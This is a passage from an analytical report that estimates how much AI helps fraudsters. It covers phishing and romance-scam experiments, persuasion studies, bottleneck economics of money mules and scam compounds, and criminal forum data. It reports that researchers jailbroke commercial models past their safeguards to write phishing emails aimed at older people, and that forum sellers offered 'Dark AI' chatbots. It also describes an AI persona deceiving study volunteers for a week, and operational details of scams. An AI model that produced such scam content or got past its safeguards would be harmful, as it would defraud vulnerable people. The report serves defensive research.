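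The average score may also understate the help available, because an offender can ask several times and needs only one usable answer. But he has to recognise which answer is usable, and a novice may not be able to.

### Phishing emails and the human expert

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested emails on 101 people recruited mostly through universities. The participants had given their university and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. The first group received a lightly adapted spam email, and the second received an email written by human experts inviting students to apply for research jobs. For the third group, an AI system searched the web for information about each person and wrote a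 personal message. The fourth group received messages from the same system after a person had checked them and corrected them where necessary.

The AI system's emails and the expert's email each drew clicks from 54 per cent of recipients, against 12 per cent for the adapted spam. The paper's claim that AI did 350 per cent better than the control group comes from the comparison with the spam. The table compares the automated emails with each alternative, with approximate intervals calculated from the paper's percentages and group sizes.

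| Comparison | Clicked | Advantage of automated AI (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 12% | +42 | +20 to +65 |
| Human expert's email | 54% | 0 | −28 to +27 |
| AI email checked by a person | 56% | −2 | −29 to +25 |

AI has a 42-point advantage over spam but none over a skilled human's message. With only 25 people per group, the intervals are wide. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and the difference between AI and spam is large enough to detect. But the data behind the claim that AI performs "on par" with experts are compatible with AI performing much better or much worse.

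Neither comparison quite matches what a real offender would do without AI. Spam from an inbox is probably weaker than what a competent fraudster would write for a university audience. The expert had an easy task, because one offer of research work suited almost everyone in the group. About 40 per cent of respondents in the AI groups said that personal details made them trust the email, against about 20 per cent in the expert group, yet the AI emails drew no more clicks than the expert's. With recipients who had less in common, a single email would probably do worse, and tailoring might help.

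The trial is more informative about time. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target to investigate four people by hand and write each of them an email. When the AI system did the work and a person checked it, the person spent 2 minutes 41 seconds. Without any checking, each email cost about four cents in computing.

Heiding and colleagues used these and other measurements to model the profit from fraud. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that between 0.6 and 7.9 per cent of clicks lead to money, a range they took from conversion rates in ordinary marketing. At the middle value of 2.35 per cent and a Russian hourly wage, a human expert in the model loses $2 an hour and the automated system earns $95.

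Much of this gap comes from one input. In the model, the human expert spends 30 minutes on each recipient, although the expert's email in the trial was a single text sent to the whole group. Spreading the 30 minutes over the group's 24 recipients raises the expert's profit in the same model to about $77 an hour. The AI system's profit is then about a quarter higher than the expert's, whereas with the original input the expert makes a loss and the AI system a large profit.

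The corrected figure applies only where many targets have something in common, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's email would not suit larger and more diverse audiences. The labour AI saves therefore depends on how much tailoring a fraud needs. A lost-phone text works without research on the recipient, so AI saves almost nothing on the first message but may save much more on the replies.

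AI may also lead an offender to choose a different kind of fraud. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that, for an attacker with a language model, an ordinary phishing attack costs $0.25 and a fully automated, personally tailored one costs $0.34. The offender may well pay the extra nine cents for the tailored attack. An experiment that compares AI-written spam with human-written spam would not detect this change.

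In a later trial, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. They had obtained the emails from several commercial models despite the models' safeguards. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people clicked on a link, which is 11 per cent of the volunteers and about 4 per cent of the 268 emails.

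This trial had no group that received human-written emails, so it shows that some older people click on AI-written messages but does not measure uplift. Its 11 per cent is not comparable with the 12 per cent for spam in the earlier trial, because the recipients, the emails and the number of messages per person all differed. The comparison between models is also weak. Emails from Meta's models drew 8 clicks out of 91 and those from OpenAI's drew none out of 33, but a few clicks more or less would change the order.

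Heiding and Lermen describe the volunteers who clicked as "compromised", which suggests more than the trial measured. One of the emails offered free coffee at a charity event, and a recipient who clicked would still have to hand over money or account details to lose anything. Among those who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the payment. The click rate may also be too low, because volunteers who know they are in a study of emails, and who receive several in a few days, are probably more careful than usual.

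### A week of conversation with a stranger

An email trial covers one message, whereas the costliest frauds may take weeks of conversation. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam that builds a relationship over weeks before proposing a fake investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in such operations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Of the 145, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

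According to the interviews, 87 per cent of the roughly 300 staff in one division in Myanmar worked on finding targets and building trust. They followed scripts and often copied and pasted their messages. The remaining 13 per cent included managers, technical staff, money launderers and the senior specialists who took over when it was time to get the victim to invest.

From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI in more detail, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily. Staff used it to improve the tone of messages, translate them into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and draft replies from the chat history. A few operations were testing whether one worker could use it to talk to several victims at once. None of the insiders reported that AI ran the trust-building stage on its own, and the main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was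 still cheaper than a model.

The profit model for phishing values an hour of human work at $5.47 or $34.55, but saving workers' time is worth much less to an operation that forces people to work and pays them little or nothing. AI may be worth more to such an operation in other ways, such as by letting workers write to victims in languages they don't speak. The researchers also expect automation to spread as models get cheaper and as raids make large compounds harder to run.

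Interviews can't show how many victims these operations would have had without ChatGPT. Gressel and colleagues also found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample does not represent the whole industry.

An experiment compared AI and human operators. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system followed the same general plan as the human partners, who were university staff with six hours of training. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

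Of the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent installed the app that the AI partner recommended and 18 per cent installed the one that the human recommended. They also rated the AI partner higher on trust overall (*p* = 0.007), though the differences on two of the five scales could have been due to chance. They sent between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages to the AI partner.

The percentages represent ten people who installed the AI partner's app and four who installed the other partner's. Because the same participants answered both requests, the strength of this evidence depends on how many of the four also installed the AI partner's app, which the paper does not report. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, gives a *p*-value of 0.03 if all four did and 0.18, which is weak evidence of any difference, if none did.

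The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI system recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some participants may have wanted one app more. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Gressel and colleagues say the ten left for reasons unrelated to the study, but the remaining 22 may have been those who enjoyed the chats most.

The main obstacle to applying the result to fraud is that the human partners were staff who chatted as part of their normal work, without the months of experience that real operators have or the threats that many of them work under. Gressel and colleagues think their staff probably did worse than a real syndicate would, and if so, the AI system's lead over professional scammers is smaller than 28 points. The experiment is still good evidence that in early 2025 an AI system could keep up a friendship for a week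 with people who did not suspect it was software, or soon dismissed the suspicion.

### Asking for real money

The largest of these experiments concerns legitimate persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, an AI system or a human tried to change people's opinions on British policy questions. Unlike the phishing trial, this study compared AI with people of several skill levels. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI models moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online did, 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters.

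The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

People who had talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's advantage over the skilled canvassers was 14.7 pence (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 18.1). Comparing Claude with the canvassers instead of the control group removes about a third of the effect, whereas the harder comparison removed all of it in the phishing trial.

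Speed may be part of the explanation. In one of the opinion experiments, the debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and spent a minute and a half on each, while the models sent nearly 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at the debaters' length and pace, the models' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and it made little difference whether the claims were accurate, which matters for fraud because an offender has no reason to keep to the truth.

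The researchers didn't repeat the speed test with donations, so the 14.7 pence may have another cause. They also disabled copying and pasting and stopped people from typing while waiting for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but it also prevented people from using ready-made messages, as scam workers do all day. A model's speed advantage would be smaller against an operator with a good script.

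Even a real donation differs from a fraud loss. The participants were giving away up to £1 that they had just received, to a charity they had probably heard of. A fraudster has to get someone to part with savings, and has to create the trust that Save the Children already has. Hackenburg and colleagues found no remaining effect when they offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later. The lack of a lasting effect is less reassuring for fraud than for politics, because a fraudster may need only one payment, and in a longer scam he can keep talking to the victim.

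### Information, persuasion and time

These experiments measure three different things. The study by Mai and colleagues measures information, or whether a model tells an offender something useful that he could not easily have found. The phishing trials, the week-long chats and the donations measure persuasion, or how often a message or conversation works on the person who receives it. The only evidence here on labour saved comes from the 34 minutes of manual work that the phishing researchers timed, the interviews with scam workers and, indirectly, the speed test.

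AI can give fraudsters little new information and still save them a lot of labour, because the people who commit most fraud already know how to do it. The workers in Myanmar had playbooks and training, so a model that only repeated the playbook would score two on Mai's scale for information access. The same model could still translate and draft their messages all day. In the phishing trial, a professional who switched from manual work to checking AI-written emails would reach about 12 times as many people per hour, even if he learned nothing and each email worked no better. In the four-factor model, *N* and *P* would stay the same and *A* would rise.

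That is the largest possible rise in *A*, for a fraud that needs individual research on every target. Just as the information result doesn't settle how AI affects fraud in general, a large time saving for professionals is weak evidence about whether AI creates new offenders. A novice who saves half an hour on an email may still not know what to do when the recipient answers.

None of these experiments properly measures how much labor AI saves, because each fixes the number of targets. Heiding and colleagues sent one email to each participant, and Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each conversation to one persuader. A better design would give novices and experienced salespeople the same working day, with or without AI, let them contact as many consenting volunteers as they could manage, and count the total donations. Comparing AI's effect on the two groups would show whether it mainly creates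 new persuaders or makes existing ones faster. Researchers have already compared novices with and without AI in a biology laboratory, but the fraud studies include no such comparison.

Even that trial would give an upper estimate of what AI adds to fraud. Volunteers' donations reach a charity without difficulty, but a fraudster who persuades 12 times as many people also has to cash out 12 times as many payments.

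## Finding the step that limits fraud

If a fraudster can persuade victims faster than he can cash out, cashing out is his *bottleneck*, the step that limits his total output, and improving the other steps adds little. An analyst who knows the bottleneck can judge whether a better chatbot will raise losses slightly or several times over. She can calculate the effect in two ways, from capacity or from cost.

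### Two models of a bottleneck

In the capacity model, each step can support only so many completed frauds a month, and the scarcest step sets the total:

$$\text{Output} = \min(K_1, K_2, \dots, K_n)$$

Each *K* is the number of completed frauds that one step could support on its own. Suppose a gang running the lost-phone fraud has enough phone numbers for 900 frauds a month, enough staff to hold the conversations for 200, and enough mule accounts to cash out 120. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) The mule accounts limit its output to 120. A chatbot that makes conversation ten times faster raises the capacity of the conversation step to 2,000, but output stays at 120. If the staff could have handled only 60 frauds, the same chatbot would have doubled output to 120, where the mule accounts would have become the limit.

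The cost model asks how much cheaper the whole operation becomes. Suppose conversation accounts for 60 per cent of the gang's costs, and phone numbers, mules and everything else for the other 40 per cent. If AI makes conversation ten times cheaper, its 60 units of cost shrink to 6 and the total shrinks from 100 to 46, so the operation becomes about 2.2 times cheaper. Even if conversation cost nothing, the other 40 units would remain, so the operation can never become more than 2.5 times cheaper. For a step that makes up a share *s* of costs and becomes *k* times cheaper, the general formula is

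$$\text{Times cheaper} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The result depends heavily on *s*:

| Conversation's share of cost | Conversation ten times cheaper | Conversation free |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times cheaper overall | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 87% | 4.6 times | 7.7 times |

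The last row uses the share of staff who found targets and built trust in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described. This probably overstates the saving, because trafficked workers cost the gang less than managers or money launderers, so conversation's share of cost should be below its share of staff.

The capacity model fits a short period, when the gang can't find more mules at any price. Over a year or two, the gang can usually buy more of whatever it lacks, so the cost model fits better. But the price of the scarce item may rise as every gang tries to buy more of it, and mule recruiters may end up with much of the money that AI saves.

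The ceiling of 2.5 applies to the cost of each fraud, not to total harm. Suppose that defrauding a person with modest savings costs a gang $1,000 and brings in $800, so the gang leaves such people alone. If the cost falls to 46 per cent of its old level, or $460, the gang makes $340 from each of them and has a reason to pursue them all. If there are many such people, the number of frauds could grow by a factor of much more than 2.2.

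### Stolen passwords and money mules

The best-developed argument that the bottleneck lies near the end of a fraud concerns stolen bank passwords. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's liability to $50 when a thief makes electronic transfers from an account. Most banks refund everything. If a password were enough to send money somewhere irreversibly and without a trace, any dishonest customer could send her own money to herself, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks can afford the guarantee, so they must be able to reverse most such transfers. Taking small sums to avoid notice doesn't help the thief much. If he takes $10 at a time, he has an even chance of reaching $10,000 undetected only if each transfer has less than a 0.07 per cent chance of detection.

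Thieves therefore use money mules, often people who believe they have found a job handling payments from home. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires on the other $8,100. The wire is irreversible because the mule authorised it in person. When the victim reports the theft, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule. This leaves the mule $8,100 in debt, so the thief has in effect stolen that amount from the mule.

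Each theft uses up a mule, because banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most received a single transfer. Researchers saw Torpig, a network of infected computers, collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, the thieves would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use them all. Florêncio and Herley compare the passwords to a "large lake" that drains through a "narrow pipe" of mules. If they are right, an AI tool that doubled the number of stolen passwords would barely change the amount stolen.

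The evidence that emptying accounts is the step that limits fraud varies in quality. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts covered by Krebs, in which thieves took about $5 million from organisations and the banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. These cases support the claim that emptying accounts is hard, though journalists may hear more often about thefts where the bank recovered some of the money. The evidence from prices is weaker. Sellers on underground markets offered passwords for 5 per cent or less of the money in the accounts, which suggests that emptying the account is the valuable part of the work. But Florêncio and Herley point out that no published study had observed such a sale, and that many offers were probably dishonest.

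They also name two possible bottlenecks, mule recruitment and the banks' own fraud detection, whereas in *Phishing and Money Mules* they had pointed to mule recruitment. If mules are scarce, recruiting more of them raises losses, but if detection is the limit, many of the additional mules would have no money to forward.

Krebs disputed the idea that mules are the real victims. According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), he objected that password thieves mainly hurt small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear their own losses. Florêncio and Herley had tried to show that these losses were small. They calculated that if thieves robbed 1 per cent of the 1.25 million US businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees each year and took $10,000 from each, the total would be $125 million. The $10,000 looks too low, because the average loss after reversals in their own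 five cases was about $206,000. Those were large thefts that reached the news, so the typical loss was surely lower, but the total could still be several times their estimate. The objection affects who loses and how much, but thieves who rob a business still need a way to get the money out.

Florêncio and Herley limit their conclusions to US consumer accounts and stolen passwords, an important limit for AI-enabled fraud. In a lost-phone or romance scam, the offender never accesses the account. The victim sends the money himself, so he has authorised the payment, as the mule did when he signed for the wire. The offender therefore avoids the protection that made stolen passwords nearly worthless. He may still need mules to receive a bank transfer, but he no longer has to hide from the bank that the account holder did not agree to the payment.

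### Why an implausible email can save labour

An offender wastes a lot of time on conversation because most people who start talking to him never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this to explain why scammers mention Nigeria. This seems a bad choice for someone who wants replies, since many people already associated the country with scams. Yet on a website that collects scam emails, 51 per cent of the emails mentioned Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34 per cent mentioned some other West African country.

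Herley's answer is that the scammer doesn't want replies from everyone. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts weeks of work. An absurd story puts off the people who would see through the scam later, perhaps at the last step, after taking up a lot of the scammer's time. The few who still reply are the most likely to pay.

He expresses this with three quantities. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

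$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

If one person in 100 would pay, *G* must be at least 99 times *C*. Herley guesses that for the Nigerian scam the share is one in 10,000 or lower, so the gain would have to be at least about 10,000 times the cost. A scammer who can't reach that ratio needs to screen out people who are unlikely to pay, and the first email does this at no extra cost.

Cheap AI conversation lowers *C*. In one of Herley's examples, 1 per cent of people would pay, a success brings nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer's filter ranks a person who would pay above one who wouldn't 90 per cent of the time. The most profitable strategy is to pursue 34 per cent of those who would pay and 1.3 per cent of everyone else. Herley did not calculate what happens if conversation becomes ten times cheaper, but by his formula the scammer should then pursue about 80 per cent of those who would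 pay and 17 per cent of the rest. The scammer would have 2.4 times as many victims and talk to about 11 times as many people, most of whom would not pay.

This calculation holds *d* fixed, but AI may raise it. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that the work of persuading people, not the number of replies, limits scams, and that language models would remove this limit. They also expected more people to fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for someone claiming to be the son of a dead king. In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar similarly warned people who feel safe because they can recognise crude scams that they may not stay safe. If AI doubled *d* in the example as well as cutting *C* to a tenth, the number of victims would rise about fivefold. The experiments on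 persuasion do not show how much AI raises *d* for real victims.

Herley's explanation has a serious weakness. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he has no data on how often different emails succeed. Perhaps most Nigerian emails come from inexperienced scammers who copy an old format and rarely earn anything, while a few scammers do better with more plausible stories. Both explanations predict that AI will make opening messages more plausible, so better emails would not show which one is right. Scammers who use a chatbot to write the first email but answer replies by hand would provide a better test. If Herley is right, they should keep the absurd story because their time is still scarce, but if the bad emails reflect a lack of skill, they should drop it as soon as a free tool can write a better one.

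The same model suggests defending against scammers by wasting their time with false victims. Volunteers known as scam-baiters already did this by hand, and AI makes it possible on a larger scale. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built a system called CHATTERBOX that holds long conversations with scammers so that researchers can study their methods. In August 2026 SC Media reported on a platform whose AI personas had held more than 1,000 conversations with scammers, lasting seven or eight days on average.

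Decoys are less powerful than Herley's figures suggest. He calculates that when the share of people who would pay falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the share of the population that scammers successfully defraud falls by a factor of 45. Decoys lower the share who would pay by making the population appear ten times larger, without changing the number of real people who would pay. The number of real victims therefore falls only by a factor of 4.5, and defenders need nine convincing decoys for every real person. A scammer whose own conversations became ten times cheaper would recover almost all of that loss, because in Herley's formula a tenfold fall in the cost of a conversation (*C*) nearly offsets a tenfold fall in the share of people who would pay (*d*).

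### How a type of cybercrime grows

Whether a new fraud becomes a large one depends on more than its bottleneck. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and divides the growth of a type of cybercrime into six parts. The table applies these parts to romance-baiting, mostly with details from the interviews by Gressel and colleagues.

| Part | Question | Romance-baiting |
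|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What has to exist before the crime can start? | Dating and messaging apps, cryptocurrency |
| Barriers to entry | What does a newcomer need? | A copied investment website for about $200, social media profiles for $70 to $100 each |
| Paths to scale | How can a small operation grow? | Playbooks, standard training, forced labour |
| Bottlenecks | What slows that growth? | Possibly conversation staff, senior staff, payments or laundering |
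| Weak defence | Why don't defenders stop it? | Protection from local authorities, and fewer than 0.05 per cent of offenders caught |
| Saturation | What finally ends growth? | Competing gangs, wary targets |

The paper's summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper adds that criminals can't raise venture capital, so they have to pay for growth out of profits. Even modest savings from AI can therefore help a gang grow faster.

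Distinguishing bottlenecks from saturation is especially useful for estimating uplift. A bottleneck limits how many frauds one gang can complete, while saturation limits what all gangs can take together. Florêncio and Herley describe saturation in password theft. New thieves keep joining as long as they can make money, so each one's share falls, while banks and browser makers improve their defences. If AI lets a gang overcome its bottleneck in a saturated market, the gang may take victims from other gangs while total losses stay much the same. Hughes and colleagues report signs that saturation and the safeguards on AI models are limiting new AI-related harms in the cybercrime underground.

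The six parts are a checklist of what to look for and contain no quantities. Someone who already believes that AI will transform fraud can point to lower barriers to entry, and a sceptic can point to saturation. To choose between these views, an analyst needs evidence about a particular industry.

### What limits a scam compound

Scam compounds in Southeast Asia are the best place to look for the step that limits fraud, because they are large and hold thousands of conversations. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are purpose-built, and others are converted casinos or apartment blocks. A compound may house several scam companies, and its managers supply offices, food and lodging and arrange protection from local authorities. Workers must meet quotas under threat of violence, and inflated charges for basic amenities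 keep them in debt.

Once low-level workers have won a victim's trust, they have to hand him over to senior staff, who show him fake profits, press him to invest more and take the money. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years. Spokoyny and colleagues say the public lost the same amount to such scams, but both papers probably rely on one study, so they do not independently confirm the figure.

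Four things could limit these companies: labour, the supply of people willing to talk and pay, ways for victims to send money, and laundering. If one of them is the bottleneck, we would expect companies to pay a high price for more of it, unfinished work to pile up waiting for it, and victims' losses to rise when it becomes easier to get.

The most direct evidence points to labour as the limiting step. Workers ask targets early about their jobs, families and investment experience, and the company drops those with little potential. A company with staff time to spare would have less reason to do this. The companies also pay for guards and buildings, and risk raids, to keep workers. But insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than a language model, so it may be cheap enough that a company could bring in more people whenever it wanted more conversations. The full cost of each worker,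 including guards and bribes, would help to settle this, but the interviews don't include that figure.

Workers in these companies also do two different kinds of work. The Myanmar division had about 260 people contacting victims and building their trust, while only a few senior staff among the other 40 persuaded victims to invest. If AI made the 260 workers ten times as productive, the senior staff would receive ten times as many victims who were ready to invest. They would become the new bottleneck almost at once unless AI could do their work too.

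The companies do not seem close to running out of people willing to talk. Gressel and colleagues describe workers who manage dozens of conversations at a time. If each of the 500 sites had a single division like the one in Myanmar, and each worker handled 24 conversations, the industry would be talking to about 3.1 million people at once. That is equal to about 1 per cent of the adult population of the United States, and the companies also target Asia and Europe. The supply of people who will eventually invest may be far smaller, and publicity about wrong-number texts probably shrinks it. The best sign that this supply is running out would be a steady fall in victims per thousand conversations, which only the companies can count.

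Collecting payment seems to limit romance-baiting less than some other frauds. A romance-baiting victim who buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a fake platform makes a payment that no bank can reverse. But in some frauds, offenders send couriers to collect gold or cash in person, and the FBI's figures for 2025 put the average loss in these cases at about $430,000. Sending someone to a victim's door is slow and risky, so offenders would have little reason to do it if electronic payments always worked. In the same year, losses through cryptocurrency kiosks rose more than twice as fast as total reported losses. This is consistent with kiosks having removed an obstacle to payment, although some of those victims might otherwise have paid in another way.

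Laundering is the hardest to judge. If the $75 billion estimate is right, launderers handled about $19 billion a year, nearly as much as all the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. This capacity is large, but a large capacity can still be full. What launderers charge would be more informative. When a service is scarce, its sellers can demand more, so a fee of 40 per cent would suggest that laundering limits the companies and a fee of 5 per cent would suggest that it doesn't. (Both percentages are invented.)

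On this evidence, labour is the most likely limit for the compounds, followed by senior staff, but this conclusion deserves only modest confidence. The evidence that cash-out limits theft with stolen passwords is much stronger. A forecaster who applied either finding to all fraud would probably be wrong about most of it.

### When the bottleneck moves

Both models can understate the danger of AI because they treat the other steps as fixed. Criminals have a strong incentive to work on whatever limits them, and AI may help them do it. The history of payment fraud gives some support to this objection. In 2011, the need for mules limited password thieves, but scams in which victims send irreversible payments themselves avoid much of that problem.

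AI could also help recruit mules, a step that once seemed safely beyond its reach. Recruitment seems to consist largely of persuasive conversation, since the recruit has to believe in a job that doesn't exist. Florêncio and Herley describe the stolen password as only a small part of that deception. If an AI system can build trust with a victim for a week, it can presumably do the same with a job-seeker.

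In the cost model, the gang's costs are 46 units after AI makes conversation ten times cheaper, and 40 of those units are unrelated to conversation. If AI then makes half of those 40 units ten times cheaper, the total falls to 28, the operation is 3.6 times cheaper than at the start, and the ceiling rises from 2.5 to 5. Each further step that AI takes over raises the ceiling again, so a single large effect that arrives late is as plausible as a steady increase.

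Some steps will limit fraud for longer than others. A better chatbot can't stop a bank from freezing an account after one transfer or give a mule a second clean record. Defenders can also focus on the step that still limits fraud. In the capacity example, where offenders can handle enough conversations for 2,000 frauds a month but can cash out only 120, banks could cut the total to 60 by closing half the mule accounts, however good the chatbot was. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a bottleneck will protect people permanently, but not the weaker claim that harm will grow only as fast as offenders can expand capacity at the slowest remaining step.

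An analyst can check whether the bottleneck is moving. If AI is easing the shortage of people to talk to victims, scam companies should employ fewer low-level workers for each senior one, and traffickers should find fewer buyers. If the shortage has moved to cash-out, launderers and mule recruiters should charge more, offenders should put more money through each account before it closes, and stolen money should sit longer before anyone moves it. The most worrying combination would be falling staff numbers and steady fees, since that would mean AI had relieved one shortage without running into another.

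Police action provides a cleaner test because it removes one step and leaves the others alone. Suppose investigators shut down a large laundering service while the compounds carry on as before. If losses fall for months, laundering was the limit. If the companies switch to another service within weeks and losses hardly change, laundering had spare capacity. A raid that frees thousands of workers tests labour in the same way, and comparing raids over several years would show whether losses still fall when workers leave.

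## Following how offenders adopt AI and adapt

Raids and laundering fees can take months or years to show that a bottleneck has moved. Analysts can learn sooner how offenders use AI by reading their messages to each other and their chatbot prompts, asking the people who fight them, and counting the traces they leave online. Analysts may find that offenders are talking about AI, trying it, using it routinely, or defrauding more people with it, and only the last of these counts as harm.

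| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public crime forums | Talk, advertisements, requests for help, prices | Closed groups, and people with no reason to post |
| AI companies' threat reports | What offenders typed into one company's models | Other companies' models, models run offline, most losses |
| Interviews with defenders | Attacks that reached or alarmed them | Attacks nobody noticed, and what offenders would have done without AI |
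| Technical traces, such as fake websites | Counts over long periods | Who made them, and whether AI helped |

### What offenders write on the forums

Hughes and colleagues compared the posts in CrimeBB with two imagined futures. In the more disruptive one, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex after the animated series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents do the work of a whole criminal gang and are sold as a product that one buyer can run for income with little or no staff. They call the other Vibercrime, after "vibe coding", which means telling a chatbot in plain language what a program should do and letting it write the code. In this future, skilled offenders work somewhat faster and some beginners join in with fragile tools they don't understand, but the underground's services and business models stay the same.

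To see which future the evidence resembled, the researchers collected 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that contained words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "AI". They read 3,203 closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. Some of the 3,203 came from random samples, and an AI model selected the rest as relevant to vibe coding. The model's selection alone would have been misleading because it was overwhelmingly about programming, while the random samples contained other uses of AI that were far more common.

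In the threads, AI had done little for beginners, which falls short of even the lower future. Much of the early excitement concerned "Dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertised as free of safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that newcomers had learned to hack or built working tools with them. In 2024, people who claimed to have made one of these products admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. An earlier study cited by Hughes and colleagues found that 212 services selling access to such models ran on only eight underlying systems, so counting products greatly overstates the variety of tools.

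Ordinary chatbots did help people who could already program. These people used them instead of searching for error messages and copying snippets of code, and they knew enough to spot mistakes. Beginners often can't tell which part of a program has failed, and the forums are full of ready-made scripts that others have tested. Compared with those scripts, a chatbot gives beginners close to zero uplift.

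Search-engine fraud shows that offenders can adopt AI widely without gaining much from it. These offenders fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. From 2024 they complained of falling income, which they blamed on people asking chatbots instead of searching and on the AI summaries that Google places above its results. They responded by using language models to produce many more pages, to make up for the lower return on each.

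Some romance scammers described similar pressure on their business. They used AI to hold more conversations at once, make a few conversations more convincing, and get fake profiles past identity checks. One claimed to answer victims with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, a live deepfake video call. Others complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead, or had grown suspicious of anything that looked automated. A few concluded that a real person had become more valuable and could charge more.

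Hughes and colleagues base their sceptical conclusion partly on finding almost no AI tools or guides on forums for running servers, managing networks of hijacked computers or cashing out. They argue that if AI had transformed a type of crime, forum members would be selling tools and writing guides for it, as they did with earlier innovations. This argument is good where offenders need specialised tools, but weak where an ordinary subscription is enough, because nobody can charge much for what ChatGPT already offers. For example, when forum members asked for bots that browse websites like a human, others told them to use the mainstream products.

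People may stop asking about a method because it has begun to work. Hughes and colleagues suggest this is why threads about writing articles automatically peaked early and then declined. A decline in threads about cloned voices could mean that the methods work or that they don't, and the thread count alone would not show which.

Their later data run to July 2026 and show use spreading without obvious gains. From January 2026, forum members began using Anthropic's Claude on a large scale, mostly to write software that any business might need. Beginners still complained that they got nothing useful from Claude. Others finished a project but failed to make money from it. In one typical thread, people mentioned supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

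The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years. The AI model selected 548 of the 575 threads that the researchers read, and its selection had exaggerated talk of programming in the earlier data. A separate count of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the interest is real, but programming may be a smaller part of it than it is in the sample.

### Where AI appears in the chain of a fraud

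CrimeBB covers many kinds of cybercrime, so it is of little use for finding which stage of a fraud AI has reached. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *All the Pieces Matter!*, using Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymity network Tor. They started from its main fraud community, followed references to others, and kept nine, with 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the nine into six stages and searched for AI product names and terms such as "deepfake".

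| Stage | Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, refund fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

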